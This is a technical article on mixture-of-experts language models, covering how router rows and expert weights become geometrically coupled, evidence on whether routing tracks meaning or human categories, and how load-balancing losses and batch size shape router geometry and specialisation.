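An expert begins by multiplying the hidden state by its input matrices. Let u be one row of such a matrix, so that it produces the number a = u · h, known as a preactivation. The training loss L depends on u only through a, and increasing an entry of u changes a in proportion to the matching entry of h. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to u is

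∇ᵤL = (∂L/∂a) h

The router row pᵢ for the same expert produces the logit gᵢ = pᵢ · h, so

∇L with respect to pᵢ = (∂L/∂gᵢ) h

Both gradients are the token's hidden state h multiplied by a single number. If a higher score for this expert would reduce the loss, a step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of h to the router row. This raises the expert's score for that token and for any other token whose hidden state has a positive dot product with h. If a higher score would increase the loss, the step subtracts a small multiple of h. After many steps, the router row and each row of the expert's input matrices equal their starting values plus weighted sums of hidden states. Ahrac and colleagues call the resulting relation between these rows geometric coupling.

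The weights of any linear map receive gradients along its input, so the form of these gradients is not special to routers. Token selection could make the coupling specific to each expert. An expert learns only from the tokens the router sends to it. Its router row learns from exactly the same tokens only if a token has no effect on the rows of experts it isn't sent to.

Whether an unselected expert's router row gets a gradient from the prediction loss depends on whether the layer masks that expert before or after the softmax. In the main derivation, the layer masks unselected experts first, which gives the weights defined earlier, with the sum only over the selected set K. The output then doesn't depend on an unselected expert's logit, so its router row gets no gradient from that loss.

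Other designs apply the softmax to all the experts first and then pick the top k, as in the formula that Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers*, give for the standard layer. Call these weights qᵢ. If the layer uses them unchanged, the logit gⱼ of an unselected expert still affects the output, because it appears in the denominator of every weight. Its gradient is

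∂L/∂gⱼ = −qⱼ Σᵢ qᵢ (∂L/∂qᵢ), with the sum over the selected experts

This is generally not zero, so every unselected row also moves along h, by an amount proportional to qⱼ, and gradually accumulates contributions from tokens that its expert never processes. The effect is smallest for experts with very low scores and can be considerable when scores are nearly tied. If the layer instead rescales the selected weights to sum to 1, the common denominator cancels and the result is the same as with masking.

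The appendix to Ahrac and colleagues' paper defines the weights with an unmasked softmax, although the argument about unselected experts needs a masked one. Not every router can use a masked softmax. With k = 1, it always gives the chosen expert a weight of 1, so the prediction loss would send no gradient to the router. A load-balancing loss can also send gradients to the router's rows for unselected experts, whichever softmax the layer uses for its output.

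Even with masking, the shared history does not guarantee that the router and expert rows point the same way, because the numbers that multiply h differ between rows and may have opposite signs. AdamW, the usual optimiser for large models, also rescales each coordinate separately, so its updates need not lie along h.

### Do routers and experts agree in practice?

Ahrac and colleagues tested whether router scores are coupled to the size of experts' preactivations in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using the titles of 1,000 English Wikipedia articles. At the last token of each title, they recorded the router's score for each selected expert and the overall size of that expert's preactivations. Each expert combines the outputs of two input matrices, called gate and up, so they measured the preactivations from each matrix separately. After they standardised the values within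 each layer and expert, higher router scores went with larger preactivations for both matrices in all three models.

A second test compared selected and unselected experts on the same tokens, so tokens that produce larger values in every expert could not explain the difference. The table gives the average difference in preactivation size, in standard deviations, and the number of layers in which the selected experts had larger values.

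| Model | Gate difference | Layers | Up difference | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.47 | 16 of 16 | +0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | +0.17 | 48 of 48 | −0.01 | 13 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 | 22 of 40 | +0.28 | 39 of 40 |

Only OLMoE shows the expected pattern for both matrices. In each of the other models, one matrix shows it clearly and the other hardly at all.

The coupling also changes during training. In OLMoE, the correlation between router scores and preactivations was present after 5,000 steps, the earliest point tested. It weakened after 20,000 steps but stayed positive. In a smaller model that Ahrac and colleagues trained, the correlation rose early and then declined. It remained higher when each router row was paired with its own expert than when rows and experts were paired at random.

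In their last test, the researchers checked whether experts use the information along their router row. After OLMoE had chosen its experts, they removed the part of each selected expert's input that lay along its router row, one layer at a time, and kept the choice of experts and their weights unchanged. For comparison, they separately removed each of 32 other directions, all perpendicular to the router row and derived from the same expert's input matrices. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the prediction loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control did. In layer 13, removing it lowered the loss slightly.

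The median is a fairly lenient comparison. In every layer except one, at least one of the 32 controls did more damage than the router direction, though the router direction was among the five most damaging in 14 layers. The experiment is good evidence that OLMoE's experts use information along their router rows, but other directions in their inputs can matter more.

Do and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the coupling is incomplete. They derived a second set of routing scores from the experts' own weights and blended them with the learned router's scores. In gpt-oss-20b, this raised average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 48.8% to 55.2% without further training. They tuned the blend on data from the tasks, which may account for some of the gain. They also report that the new method and the original router chose mostly different experts, so the experts' weights seem to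 contain useful routing information that the router rows lack.

### Where a match with human categories could come from

This mechanism doesn't use human categories, so if tokens that people judge similar go to the same experts, the information used to group them must already be in their hidden states.

The routes can still match human categories better or worse than the distances do. In the earlier toy example, dog was (10, 1), wolf (−10, 1), leash (10, −1) and car (−10, −1), and cosine similarity wrongly paired dog with leash. A router with the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) would send dog and wolf to one expert and leash and car to the other, which is how people would sort them. A router with the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would send dog and leash to one expert and wolf and car to the other. Both routers give each expert two words, and training would favour whichever split gave better predictions.

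## Are inputs with similar meanings sent to the same experts?

The first researchers to look for a pattern in how trained language models choose experts checked which tokens and topics each expert received.

### Early reports on tokens and topics

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024), written by Mixtral's developers, reports no obvious link between a text's topic and the choice of experts, but it does report some links with syntax. For example, the tokens that indent lines of code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. In the higher layers, neighbouring tokens also shared experts much more often than expected by chance.

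*OpenMoE* (2024) makes the stronger claim that, in another open model, a given token always goes to the same expert whatever its context. Similar tokens, such as "will" and "would" or "has" and "had", also tended to share an expert. These assignments settled very early in training. The paper's explanation is that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending the token elsewhere raises the loss, so training returns the token to that expert.

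By contrast, Wang and colleagues cite *OLMoE* (2024) as evidence that texts from different domains activate markedly different experts. They suggest that Mixtral is an exception because its developers probably made the experts by copying parts of an already trained model. However, *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats Mixtral's topic analysis on a newer model and again finds little variation. For each expert and text source, it divides the source's share of the expert's tokens by the source's share of all tokens. If a source supplied 6% of an expert's tokens but 3% of all tokens, the ratio would be 2. Most ratios were close to 1 or below it.

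These results conflict less than they seem. A router that responded only to tokens would still use different experts for different domains, because domains use different words. One OpenMoE expert strongly preferred "=", "and" and line breaks, which are more frequent in mathematics and code, so a count by domain could easily make it look like an expert in those subjects. A router could also respond to meaning without separating text by source, as *RouterInterp* acknowledges. To separate the effects of tokens and meaning, researchers have to hold one fixed and vary the other.

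### One word in two senses

Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context, and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b routed it to. The experts were mostly the same in the first layer but diverged in later ones. The pattern was similar for a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts. Wang and colleagues believe that OpenMoE's routing ignored context because the model had not been trained for long enough.

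*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) offers another explanation, that the OpenMoE analysis did not separate the layers. This study compared many programs that a model had generated from the same opening text, and measured how much *different* tokens overlapped in the experts they used. The overlap was the number of experts used by both tokens divided by the number used by either. It was about 0.09 in the first layer and 0.22 in layer 14, which was 14 times the level expected by chance. Different tokens in a similar context can therefore use some of the same experts, especially in the middle of the network.

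Routing can change more in models with many experts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that 86% of the experts that processed the word "bank" differed between a river context and a finance context. But any change in the surrounding text alters the hidden state, so this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many experts would differ between two sentences that both use "bank" in the financial sense.

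*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) compared the experts selected for 1,000 pairs of sentences from Word-in-Context, a benchmark in which both sentences in a pair contain the same target word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. For instance, people carry camping gear in one sense of "carry", and sound carries over water in another. For each sentence, the researchers asked the model to define the target word in context and supplied the start of an answer, ending at that word. They then counted the experts that the two prompts in each pair shared in each layer.

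Some sharing happens by chance. If a layer has N experts and picks k of them at random for each input, any one of the first input's experts has a k/N chance of being among the second input's. The expected number in common is therefore k²/N. Olson and colleagues corrected for this with the score

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

where o is the observed number of shared experts. The score is 0 at the chance level and 1 when the two sets are identical. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts in each layer, so the chance level is 64/256, or 0.25 experts. If two inputs share 4 experts, the score is 3.75/7.75, or about 0.48. Mixtral picks 2 of 8, so the chance level is 0.5, and two inputs that share one expert score only 0.33. Both pairs have half their experts in common, but this is less surprising in Mixtral.

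The correction assumes that a random input is equally likely to go to any expert. If 16 of DeepSeek-R1's 256 experts instead received half of all selections in a layer, two unrelated inputs would share about 1.07 experts on average and score about 0.11. A score above zero is therefore weak evidence of shared meaning. The difference between same-sense and different-sense pairs is more reliable, because a few popular experts would raise both scores.

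Olson and colleagues tested six models, two each from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families. In all six, pairs with the same sense shared more experts than pairs with different senses, and the difference averaged over layers was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The difference was usually greatest in the middle layers, where other researchers have found that hidden states capture meaning best. It was generally larger in larger models, though it was also pronounced in Llama-4-Scout, a model of moderate size.

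The differences were small, at most around 0.06 on the score's scale. For a model that picks 8 of 256 experts, that is slightly less than half an expert per layer (0.06 × 7.75). Even pairs with different senses shared far more experts than chance would predict, which is unsurprising because the target word and the wording of the request were the same.

It's also not certain that the sense itself causes the difference. Two sentences about carrying loads probably share more words than a sentence about loads and one about sound, and attention mixes information from neighbouring words into the target word's hidden state. The model was also about to write a definition, and different senses need different definitions. The effect might be weaker when a model only reads the word in running text.

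A second experiment kept the sentence fixed and replaced one word, using SWORDS, a benchmark of substitutes rated by humans. In "My last show was glorious!", replacing "glorious" with "splendid" preserves the meaning, while "notable" changes it. In all six models, the original word shared more experts with the equivalent substitute than with the other one (p < 0.0001). This suggests that words with similar meanings take somewhat similar routes even when they are spelled differently. The router wouldn't need context to do this, because a router with a fixed expert for each token could still group "glorious" with "splendid", as OpenMoE grouped "will" with "would". Part of the change in routing may also be a response to odd sentences that poor substitutes can create, as in another example that replaces "forgive" with "efface" in "Will you forgive me today".

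### Router scores and human ratings of sentences

Olson and colleagues used benchmarks that divide pairs into two groups, whereas people judge similarity by degree. *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model for Free* (Li and Zhou, 2024) compared routing with graded human ratings of sentence pairs.

Li and Zhou gave each sentence to a model and took the softmax weights that the routers assigned at the last token. They joined the weights from all layers into one vector. For OLMoE, which has 16 layers with 64 experts each, this vector has 1,024 entries. The cosine between two such vectors measures how similarly the model routes the two sentences. They then correlated these cosines with the human ratings. For comparison, they did the same with the hidden state of the last token in the last layer.

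They ran the test with the bare sentence and again with a prompt that asked for the sentence's meaning in one word. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human ratings over eight datasets. The final column shows the correlation for a weighted sum of the two cosines.

| Model | Prompt | Hidden state | Routing weights | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | None | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
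| DeepSeekMoE-16B | One word | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | None | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | One word | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| OLMoE | None | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| OLMoE | One word | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Without a prompt, routing weights matched human judgements better than hidden states did in two of the three models. The prompt improved both measures but helped hidden states more, leaving them well ahead of routing weights in two models and level with them in the third. Hidden states probably gained more because the last layer's hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token. After a bare sentence, that token may have little to do with the sentence's meaning, but after the prompt it should be a one-word summary.

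The correlations show real agreement between routing weights and human ratings, but this agreement doesn't require a sophisticated grasp of meaning. Li and Zhou list a score of 0.61 for GloVe's fixed word vectors, which ignore context, and none of the routing scores exceeds this. Two sentences with similar meanings often contain the same or similar words, so a router that responded mainly to tokens could produce a good part of the agreement. SimCSE, a much smaller model trained with supervision to compare sentences, scored 0.80.

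The comparison between routing and hidden states is also uneven, because the routing vectors combine all the layers while the main hidden-state vector comes only from the last one. Li and Zhou tried to correct for this by averaging DeepSeekMoE's hidden states over all layers, with the one-word prompt. On five of the datasets, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.55, compared with 0.61 for routing weights. But averaging dilutes the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues found usually work best, and Li and Zhou did not test a middle layer on its own.

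Routing weights can match human similarity ratings better than the hidden states that routers compute them from, because a router may happen to discard some of the directions that distort the cosine similarity between hidden states.

Li and Zhou describe hidden states and routing weights as complementary, partly because the similarities computed from them had a correlation of only 0.51 across nine prompts. But hidden-state similarities obtained with different prompts had an average correlation of only 0.52 with each other. The average for routing weights was 0.63, so routing was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The gains in the last column of the table are better evidence that the two kinds of vector complement each other, though some of the gain may come from adding information from earlier layers.

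These results concern the weights given to all the experts, including those the layer then leaves out. When experts have nearly equal weights, a small difference can change which ones are selected, so the results don't show how closely the final choice of experts follows human ratings.

### Human dimensions in an image router

*Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) reports a more detailed test. It uses the 66 dimensions that Hebart's group fitted to human judgements of the THINGS objects to predict a router's scores for images.

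Small image networks learned from 100,000 unlabelled photographs to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph and different vectors to different photographs. After three shared blocks of layers, a router picked 2 experts from a set of 4, 8 or 16. The router used a small convolutional network, which is more complex than the single matrix used by routers in language models.

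The researchers passed one image of each of the 1,854 THINGS objects through a network with four experts and recorded every expert's router logit. They then fitted a regression to predict each expert's logits from the 66 human dimensions and tested it on held-out objects. For comparison, they forced every image through every expert, measured the length of the expert's output vector, and predicted this response in the same way. In the table, r² is the share of the variation that the human dimensions explained.

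| Expert | r² for router logit | Strongest dimensions for logit | r² for response | Strongest dimensions for response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | furnishing, electronics | 0.14 | electronics, black |
| 1 | 0.53 | animal, powdery or earthy | 0.13 | fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky |
| 2 | 0.54 | furnishing, transport | 0.20 | transport, long or thin |
| 3 | 0.42 | animal, food | 0.14 | animal, body part |

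The human dimensions explained about half of the variation in the router's scores but much less of the variation in the experts' responses. Images with high router scores for an expert did not reliably produce its strongest responses. Expert 1, for example, responds most strongly to fine, repetitive patterns, although its routing alone might suggest that it handles animals and food. In a separate check with the more varied THINGS images, another expert responded most strongly to grainy textures, although it had appeared to respond most strongly to deer in photographs like those used in training.

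The experts' outputs may still contain information about what people notice, despite the low values for the responses. Those values are based only on the length of each output vector, and two images can produce outputs of the same length that point in different directions. When Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained classifiers on the full outputs, every expert's output distinguished animate from inanimate categories and, to a lesser extent, categories within each group.

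The match for the router's scores is also fairly coarse. Two of the experts respond mostly to animals and food, while the other two respond more to furniture, electronics and vehicles. A router could reach a fairly high r² by separating living or organic things from artificial ones, without sending a dog and a wolf to the same expert more reliably than a dog and a horse. It might even separate them by texture and shape, since animals and machines tend to look different in photographs. The researchers think the animate–inanimate division is the strongest because it is the largest source of variation in natural images.

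The experts' outputs showed the same division in networks that started from different random weights, so the division was not an accident of one training run. But Tangtartharakul and Storrs warn that the findings may not apply to large commercial models. They kept the total number of parameters constant, so each expert became smaller as the number of experts grew, whereas developers usually add experts to make a model larger.

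### Two solutions to the same problem

The agreement so far is strongest for broad differences in content. Wang and colleagues compared web and mathematical texts and found that texts with similar hidden states tended to use similar experts. Pairs from the same collection also had more similar hidden states than pairs from different collections, which helps to explain why earlier researchers found experts that seemed to specialise in a domain. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the pattern holds at a finer scale, within competition mathematics.

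The researchers took solutions to 30 problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament held in February 2025. Sixty language models, mostly reasoning models, had written the solutions, with four attempts per problem. The researchers then ran these texts through three mixture-of-experts models and recorded which experts each one used. They compared pairs of texts only within the same mixture-of-experts model, because expert 5 in one model has no particular relation to expert 5 in another.

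For each solution, they ranked a layer's experts by how often the reader used them and kept the smallest set that accounted for 80% of all use. They then divided the number of experts in both solutions' sets by the number in at least one. If each set has 20 experts and 15 are in both, the overlap is 15/25, or 60%.

The overlap in experts used was highest between two attempts by the same solver at the same problem. Solutions to the same problem by different solvers overlapped by only about 60% on average, no more than one solver's solutions to different problems. The pattern was consistent across layers. Wang and colleagues had expected solutions to the same problem to use the same experts whoever wrote them, and they treat the result as evidence that routing is hard for humans to interpret.

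The 60% figure is hard to interpret by itself because this measure, unlike the one Olson and colleagues used, does not correct for chance. The sets of experts for two solutions would overlap by about 33% by chance if each contained half of a layer's experts, and by about 60% if each contained three quarters. Training encourages a model to use its experts evenly, which tends to make the sets large. The differences between the conditions are therefore more informative than the percentage.

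One of those differences suggests that the content of a problem affects routing. With the same solver, the overlap was much higher between two attempts at the same problem than between solutions to different problems. Repeated names, numbers and notation may explain some of this difference, but they are part of the content too. Changing the solver reduced the overlap by about as much as changing the problem did.

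Differences in style could account for much of the solver's effect. Language models differ in how they format equations, how often they check their work, which connecting phrases they favour and how much they write. These features affect thousands of tokens in a long solution, while the ideas specific to one problem may appear in relatively few. All 30 problems also come from the same kind of competition, so one solver's answers to different problems share a good deal of mathematical vocabulary. The consistency across layers fits this explanation. Routing in the first layers depends mainly on the tokens themselves, so a difference between solvers in those layers probably reflects their choice of words.

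Differences in content, as well as style, could explain the result, since two solvers may use different methods for the same problem or one of them may get it wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to "model-specific factors" and did not control for style. One way to do so would be to have a single model rewrite all the solutions in a uniform style without changing the mathematics. If solutions to the same problem then shared many more experts, style would have been the main cause.

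The design also included no pairs that differed in both the solver and the problem, only pairs that differed in one of them or in the attempt. The results therefore cannot show whether sharing a problem raises the overlap between different solvers, which was 60%. If pairs that differed in both had an overlap of 45%, for example, a shared problem would raise the overlap by 15 points. If they also had an overlap of 60%, a shared problem would make no difference.

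The researchers also did not ask people how similar they found the solutions. They relied on their own expectation that the problem should matter more than the author. A mathematics teacher might group the solutions by problem or method, and an editor by writing style. The editor's grouping could be closer to the router's.

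## What does load balancing do to the router's geometry?

Experts that receive more tokens early in training improve faster, so the router sends them even more. A load-balancing loss usually prevents this imbalance from growing, but it also changes the router's rows, and these rows determine which differences between hidden states affect the choice of experts.

### The loss and its gradient

For a layer with N experts, the standard loss is

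L_bal = α N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of all top-k selections in a batch that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average over the batch of qᵢ, the softmax weight computed over all the experts, and α sets the strength of the loss. (Pᵢ with an index is a probability, while P alone is still the router matrix.) If the layer uses its experts evenly, N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ equals 1. If one expert receives every token with a probability close to 1, it is close to N.

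Only Pᵢ carries gradient. A tiny change to the router's rows normally leaves every top-k selection unchanged, so the derivative of the counts behind fᵢ is zero. During training, fᵢ therefore acts as a fixed penalty weight on expert i's probability, and this weight is largest for the busiest experts.

Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, work out the gradient for each logit. In the notation used here, with T tokens in the batch, the result for one token and expert k is

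∂L_bal/∂gₖ = (αN/T) qₖ (fₖ − f̄), where f̄ = Σᵢ qᵢ fᵢ

Since gₖ = pₖ · h, the gradient for the router row pₖ is the derivative of the load-balancing loss with respect to gₖ, multiplied by the token's hidden state h. The softmax gives every expert some probability, so each token can move every router row, including the rows of experts that never process it. Ahrac and colleagues argue that this breaks the coupling between routers and experts, which depends on each row being updated only by its own expert's tokens. The derivative is zero for a row whose expert's load equals f̄, and for every row when the loads are exactly equal, so their description of it as never zero is slightly too strong.

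The formula also implies that the loss's gradients with respect to the N logits sum to zero for each token. The rows of heavily used experts move away from h, while those of little-used experts move towards it. Under plain gradient descent, the loss therefore changes the differences between rows but not their average.

In a small example of the effect, two tokens have hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1), which share a large first entry. The layer has two experts and sends each token only to its top-scoring expert. Expert 1's router row is (0.3, 1).

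| Token | Logit, expert 1 | Logit, expert 2 with row (0, −1) | Logit, expert 2 with row (0.3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| (10, −1) | 2 | 1 | 4 |

If expert 2's row is (0, −1), both tokens go to expert 1. The shared entry adds 3 to expert 1's logit and nothing to expert 2's, and this gap outweighs the difference between the tokens. If expert 2's row is (0.3, −1), the shared entry adds 3 to both logits, so the tokens go to different experts.

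Gradient descent on the balancing loss moves the original rows in this direction. Expert 1 has the whole load, so each token pulls row 2 towards its hidden state and pushes row 1 away by the same amount. The second token has much more influence because the router's probabilities for it were closer to equal. The combined push on row 2 is proportional to about (2.0, −0.2), almost entirely along the shared entry. Once the first entries of the two rows are within about 0.2 of each other, the second token switches to expert 2. The loads are then equal and the gradient vanishes, although the shared entry still adds slightly more to expert 1's score.

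### Why balance requires a shared direction to cancel

Wang and colleagues generalise this example in Proposition 2. They write the hidden state of token j as hⱼ = μ + ξⱼ, where μ is the same for all tokens and the ξⱼ are independent with mean zero. They also replace the standard loss with a simpler one, the sum of the squared differences between each expert's average probability Pᵢ and an equal share, 1/N.

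If the logits are small, the softmax is approximately linear:

qᵢ ≈ 1/N + (gᵢ − ḡ)/N

where ḡ is the average of the token's N logits. Now average over the tokens. The parts ξⱼ cancel, so expert i's average logit is pᵢ · μ, and

Pᵢ ≈ 1/N + (pᵢ · μ − p̄ · μ)/N

where p̄ is the average router row. The simplified loss is therefore

Σᵢ (Pᵢ − 1/N)² ≈ (1/N²) Σᵢ (pᵢ · μ − p̄ · μ)²

This is zero only if pᵢ · μ is the same for every expert. The shared direction then adds the same amount to every logit, so it does not affect the routing.

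Wang and colleagues describe the result as the router suppressing the shared direction. Rows perpendicular to μ would satisfy the condition, but so would rows that all have the same large component along μ. In both cases μ has no effect on the routing, but in the second the rows may all point in similar directions because of the component they share.

The proposition is an idealisation, because trained routers often have logits too large for the linear approximation. Equal average probabilities also don't guarantee equal loads, because top-k selection depends on which logits are highest for each token. Suppose a router has three experts and k is 1. The first expert's logit is +0.3 for half the tokens and −0.3 for the rest, while the other two logits stay at 0. All three experts then have an average probability of about one third, but the first receives half the tokens. Using μ may also reduce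 the prediction loss, so Wang and colleagues expect only partial suppression in real models.

### The shared direction in trained models

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in gpt-oss-20b using 16 web texts. The model's hidden states align more closely with a single direction in deeper layers. After layer 11, the hidden states became noticeably more similar to one another, but the router's outputs did not. The router's rows were also less aligned with the shared direction than with the second and third strongest directions. This is what one would expect if the loss had reduced the rows' components along μ.

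Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced its experts without an auxiliary loss, showed no such suppression. But the two models also used different optimisers (Muon for Trinity-Mini, AdamW for gpt-oss-20b), and Trinity-Mini's hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less of a shared direction to suppress. The comparison is compatible with Proposition 2, but isolating the effect of the loss requires two models that differ only in how they balance load.

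Ahrac and colleagues came close to this by training two models of about one billion parameters from the same starting weights, on about 50 billion tokens each. Each model had nine mixture-of-experts layers with 64 experts per layer, and the router chose six of them for each token. One model used the balancing loss and the other used loss-free balancing, which adjusts a bias for each expert. After training, the researchers measured the average cosine between pairs of router rows in three of the layers.

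| Layer | With the loss | Loss-free |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Middle | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Last | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The router's rows were nearly three times as similar to one another with the load-balancing loss as without it, averaged over the three layers. Ahrac and colleagues call this a collapse of the router's geometry and conclude that the softmax has less information for telling experts apart.

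### Do similar rows make a worse router?

That conclusion doesn't follow from the cosines alone, because a component that all the rows share cancels in the softmax. The rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), for example, have a cosine of 0.8. For the token (10, 1) they give logits of 31 and 29, and for (10, −1) they give 29 and 31. The rows (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1) have a cosine of −0.83 but produce the same differences between logits, so the router selects the same experts with the same weights.

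A fair comparison has to centre the rows first, by subtracting the average row from each. Both pairs then become (0, 1) and (0, −1). Cosines are not much use after centring, since 64 centred rows of equal length always have an average cosine of −1/63. It is more informative to measure how long the centred rows are, how many directions they span, and how much the hidden states vary along those directions. Ahrac and colleagues argue that the differences between experts' scores shrink relative to the shared component, but the softmax depends on the absolute size of those differences. If the centred rows are roughly perpendicular, a cosine of 0.63 between the original rows leaves 37% of each row's squared length for differences between experts, compared with 82% for a cosine of 0.18. The rows with the higher cosine would have to be about one and a half times as long for the differences to be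 the same size.

The cause of the similarity is also uncertain. Ahrac and colleagues suggest that each row picks up a little of every token's hidden state, so all the rows accumulate the same average. But the gradients of the balancing loss sum to zero across the rows, so under plain gradient descent they cannot give every row a new common component. They can make the rows' components along μ more equal, which may raise the cosines. AdamW rescales the updates, which partly relaxes this restriction.

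A more direct explanation is that the model with the balancing loss also had a second penalty, the router z-loss, which the loss-free model lacked. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, give its formula, which for one token is (log Σⱼ exp gⱼ)². Its gradient for logit k is

2 qₖ log Σⱼ exp gⱼ

which has the same sign for every expert. With 64 logits near zero, the logarithm is about 4.2, so the z-loss lowers all the logits by moving every row away from the token's hidden state. If the hidden states share a direction, every row then gains a component opposite to it. This would raise the cosines between rows without affecting which experts the router chooses. A third model with the balancing loss but no z-loss would show how much of the similarity each penalty causes.

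The two models predicted text about equally well. Their perplexity on the training text was 15.09 with the loss and 15.01 without it. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. If the more similar rows had made the router much worse at separating tokens, the gap would probably have been larger, though perplexity is only a rough test of this.

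Load balancing doesn't always bring the router's weights closer together either. *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) describes a router in which each of eight experts has its own query matrix instead of a single row. The average cosine between these matrices was −0.026 with a balancing penalty and −0.004 without one. The penalty pushed the matrices slightly apart, to an average about 18% of the way from zero to the lowest possible for eight matrices.

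### Why small batches scatter a topic

Specialisation depends more clearly on whether the loss balances expert use over a few texts or over a large mixture. Large models train on many processors at once, each handling a micro-batch that often contains only a few sequences, often from a single kind of source. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training software computes fᵢ within each micro-batch and averages the resulting losses. The loss then pushes the router to spread each micro-batch evenly across all the experts, even if it contains only mathematics or only fiction.

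Suppose there are two experts, k is 1, and the router sends all the mathematics to expert 1 and all the fiction to expert 2, with probabilities close to 1. A micro-batch containing only mathematics or only fiction puts its whole load on one expert. Its loss before scaling by α is therefore 2, the highest possible value, even though the two experts have equal loads overall. If the processors share their counts before computing the loss, f₁ and f₂ are both ½, the loss is 1, and the router can keep sending mathematics and fiction to different experts.

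Proposition 2 leads to the same conclusion. In a batch of mathematics, μ includes whatever mathematical texts have in common. To balance that batch, the router must ignore this component, and to balance batches of fiction or code, it must ignore theirs. Over many batches, it therefore has to ignore the directions that distinguish the topics. In Wang and colleagues' slightly different account, constantly changing shared directions prevent the router from finding the informative ones. They say only that this might explain what Qiu and colleagues found, and nobody has tested this explanation by measuring router rows at different batch sizes.

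Qiu and colleagues trained models that counted expert use over different numbers of sequences. The table gives the average perplexity on held-out text.

| Model size | Balancing method | Sequences counted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | Loss | 4 | 8.167 |
| 3.4 billion | Loss | 512 | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | Loss-free | 4 | 8.521 |
| 3.4 billion | Loss-free | 512 | 8.080 |
| 15 billion | Loss | 16 | 5.778 |
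| 15 billion | Loss | 512 | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | Loss | 8 | 5.862 |
| 43 billion | Loss | 128 | 5.779 |

Counting each expert's tokens over more sequences helped in every case. It helped loss-free balancing most, so counting over too few sequences is a problem even without a balancing loss. If the counts come from four sequences, the biases probably shift with the topic of the latest few texts. In the smallest model, counting over 128 sequences gave most of the benefit.

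The improvement comes almost entirely from the variety of the text rather than from the lower noise of a larger count. To separate the two, Qiu and colleagues computed fᵢ from a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity in the 3.4-billion-parameter model was 8.041, almost the same as with the full count.

How often each expert was selected also changed. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, and the frequencies on English literature were nearly uniform. When the loss used the whole batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Qiu and colleagues think micro-batch balancing partly explains why the early studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE found patterns for tokens but not for topics. Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation for Mixtral, which is that its experts began as copies of one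 another.

### Other ways to balance the load

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced the bias method. The layer adds a bias bᵢ to expert i's score when it selects the top k experts, but not when it weights their outputs. After each batch, the bias moves by a small fixed step, up if the expert received less than an equal share of tokens and down if it received more. Because this rule replaces the auxiliary loss, no balancing gradient reaches the router's rows.

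In the earlier example, both tokens went to expert 1 when the router's rows were (0.3, 1) and (0, −1). Adding a bias of 2 to expert 2 changes the scores of experts 1 and 2 to 4 and 1 for the first token, and to 2 and 3 for the second, so the second token now goes to expert 2. A bias can therefore cancel the constant advantage that a shared direction gives some experts, without any change to the rows. This may be why Trinity-Mini's router showed no suppression of that direction, though its optimiser could also be the reason.

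Hou and Yurtsever compare both methods to feedback controllers. The balancing loss responds only to the current imbalance. If the prediction loss keeps favouring some experts, the two gradients settle with some imbalance left over, which a larger α reduces but never removes. The bias accumulates past errors, so it keeps growing until the imbalance is gone. Their own variant adjusts the bias in proportion to the error instead of by a fixed step. When the training data suddenly changed, it kept the load more even than either older method, at a similar perplexity.

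Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, change the rows directly. Their penalty is

L_orth = ‖P Pᵀ − I‖₁

which adds up the absolute entries of the matrix. It is zero when all the rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The idea is that such a router preserves the angles between tokens, so similar tokens get similar scores. This is exactly true only for the part of each hidden state that lies in the space spanned by the rows. Their larger model has 32 experts and 1,536-dimensional hidden states, so the router still ignores most directions.

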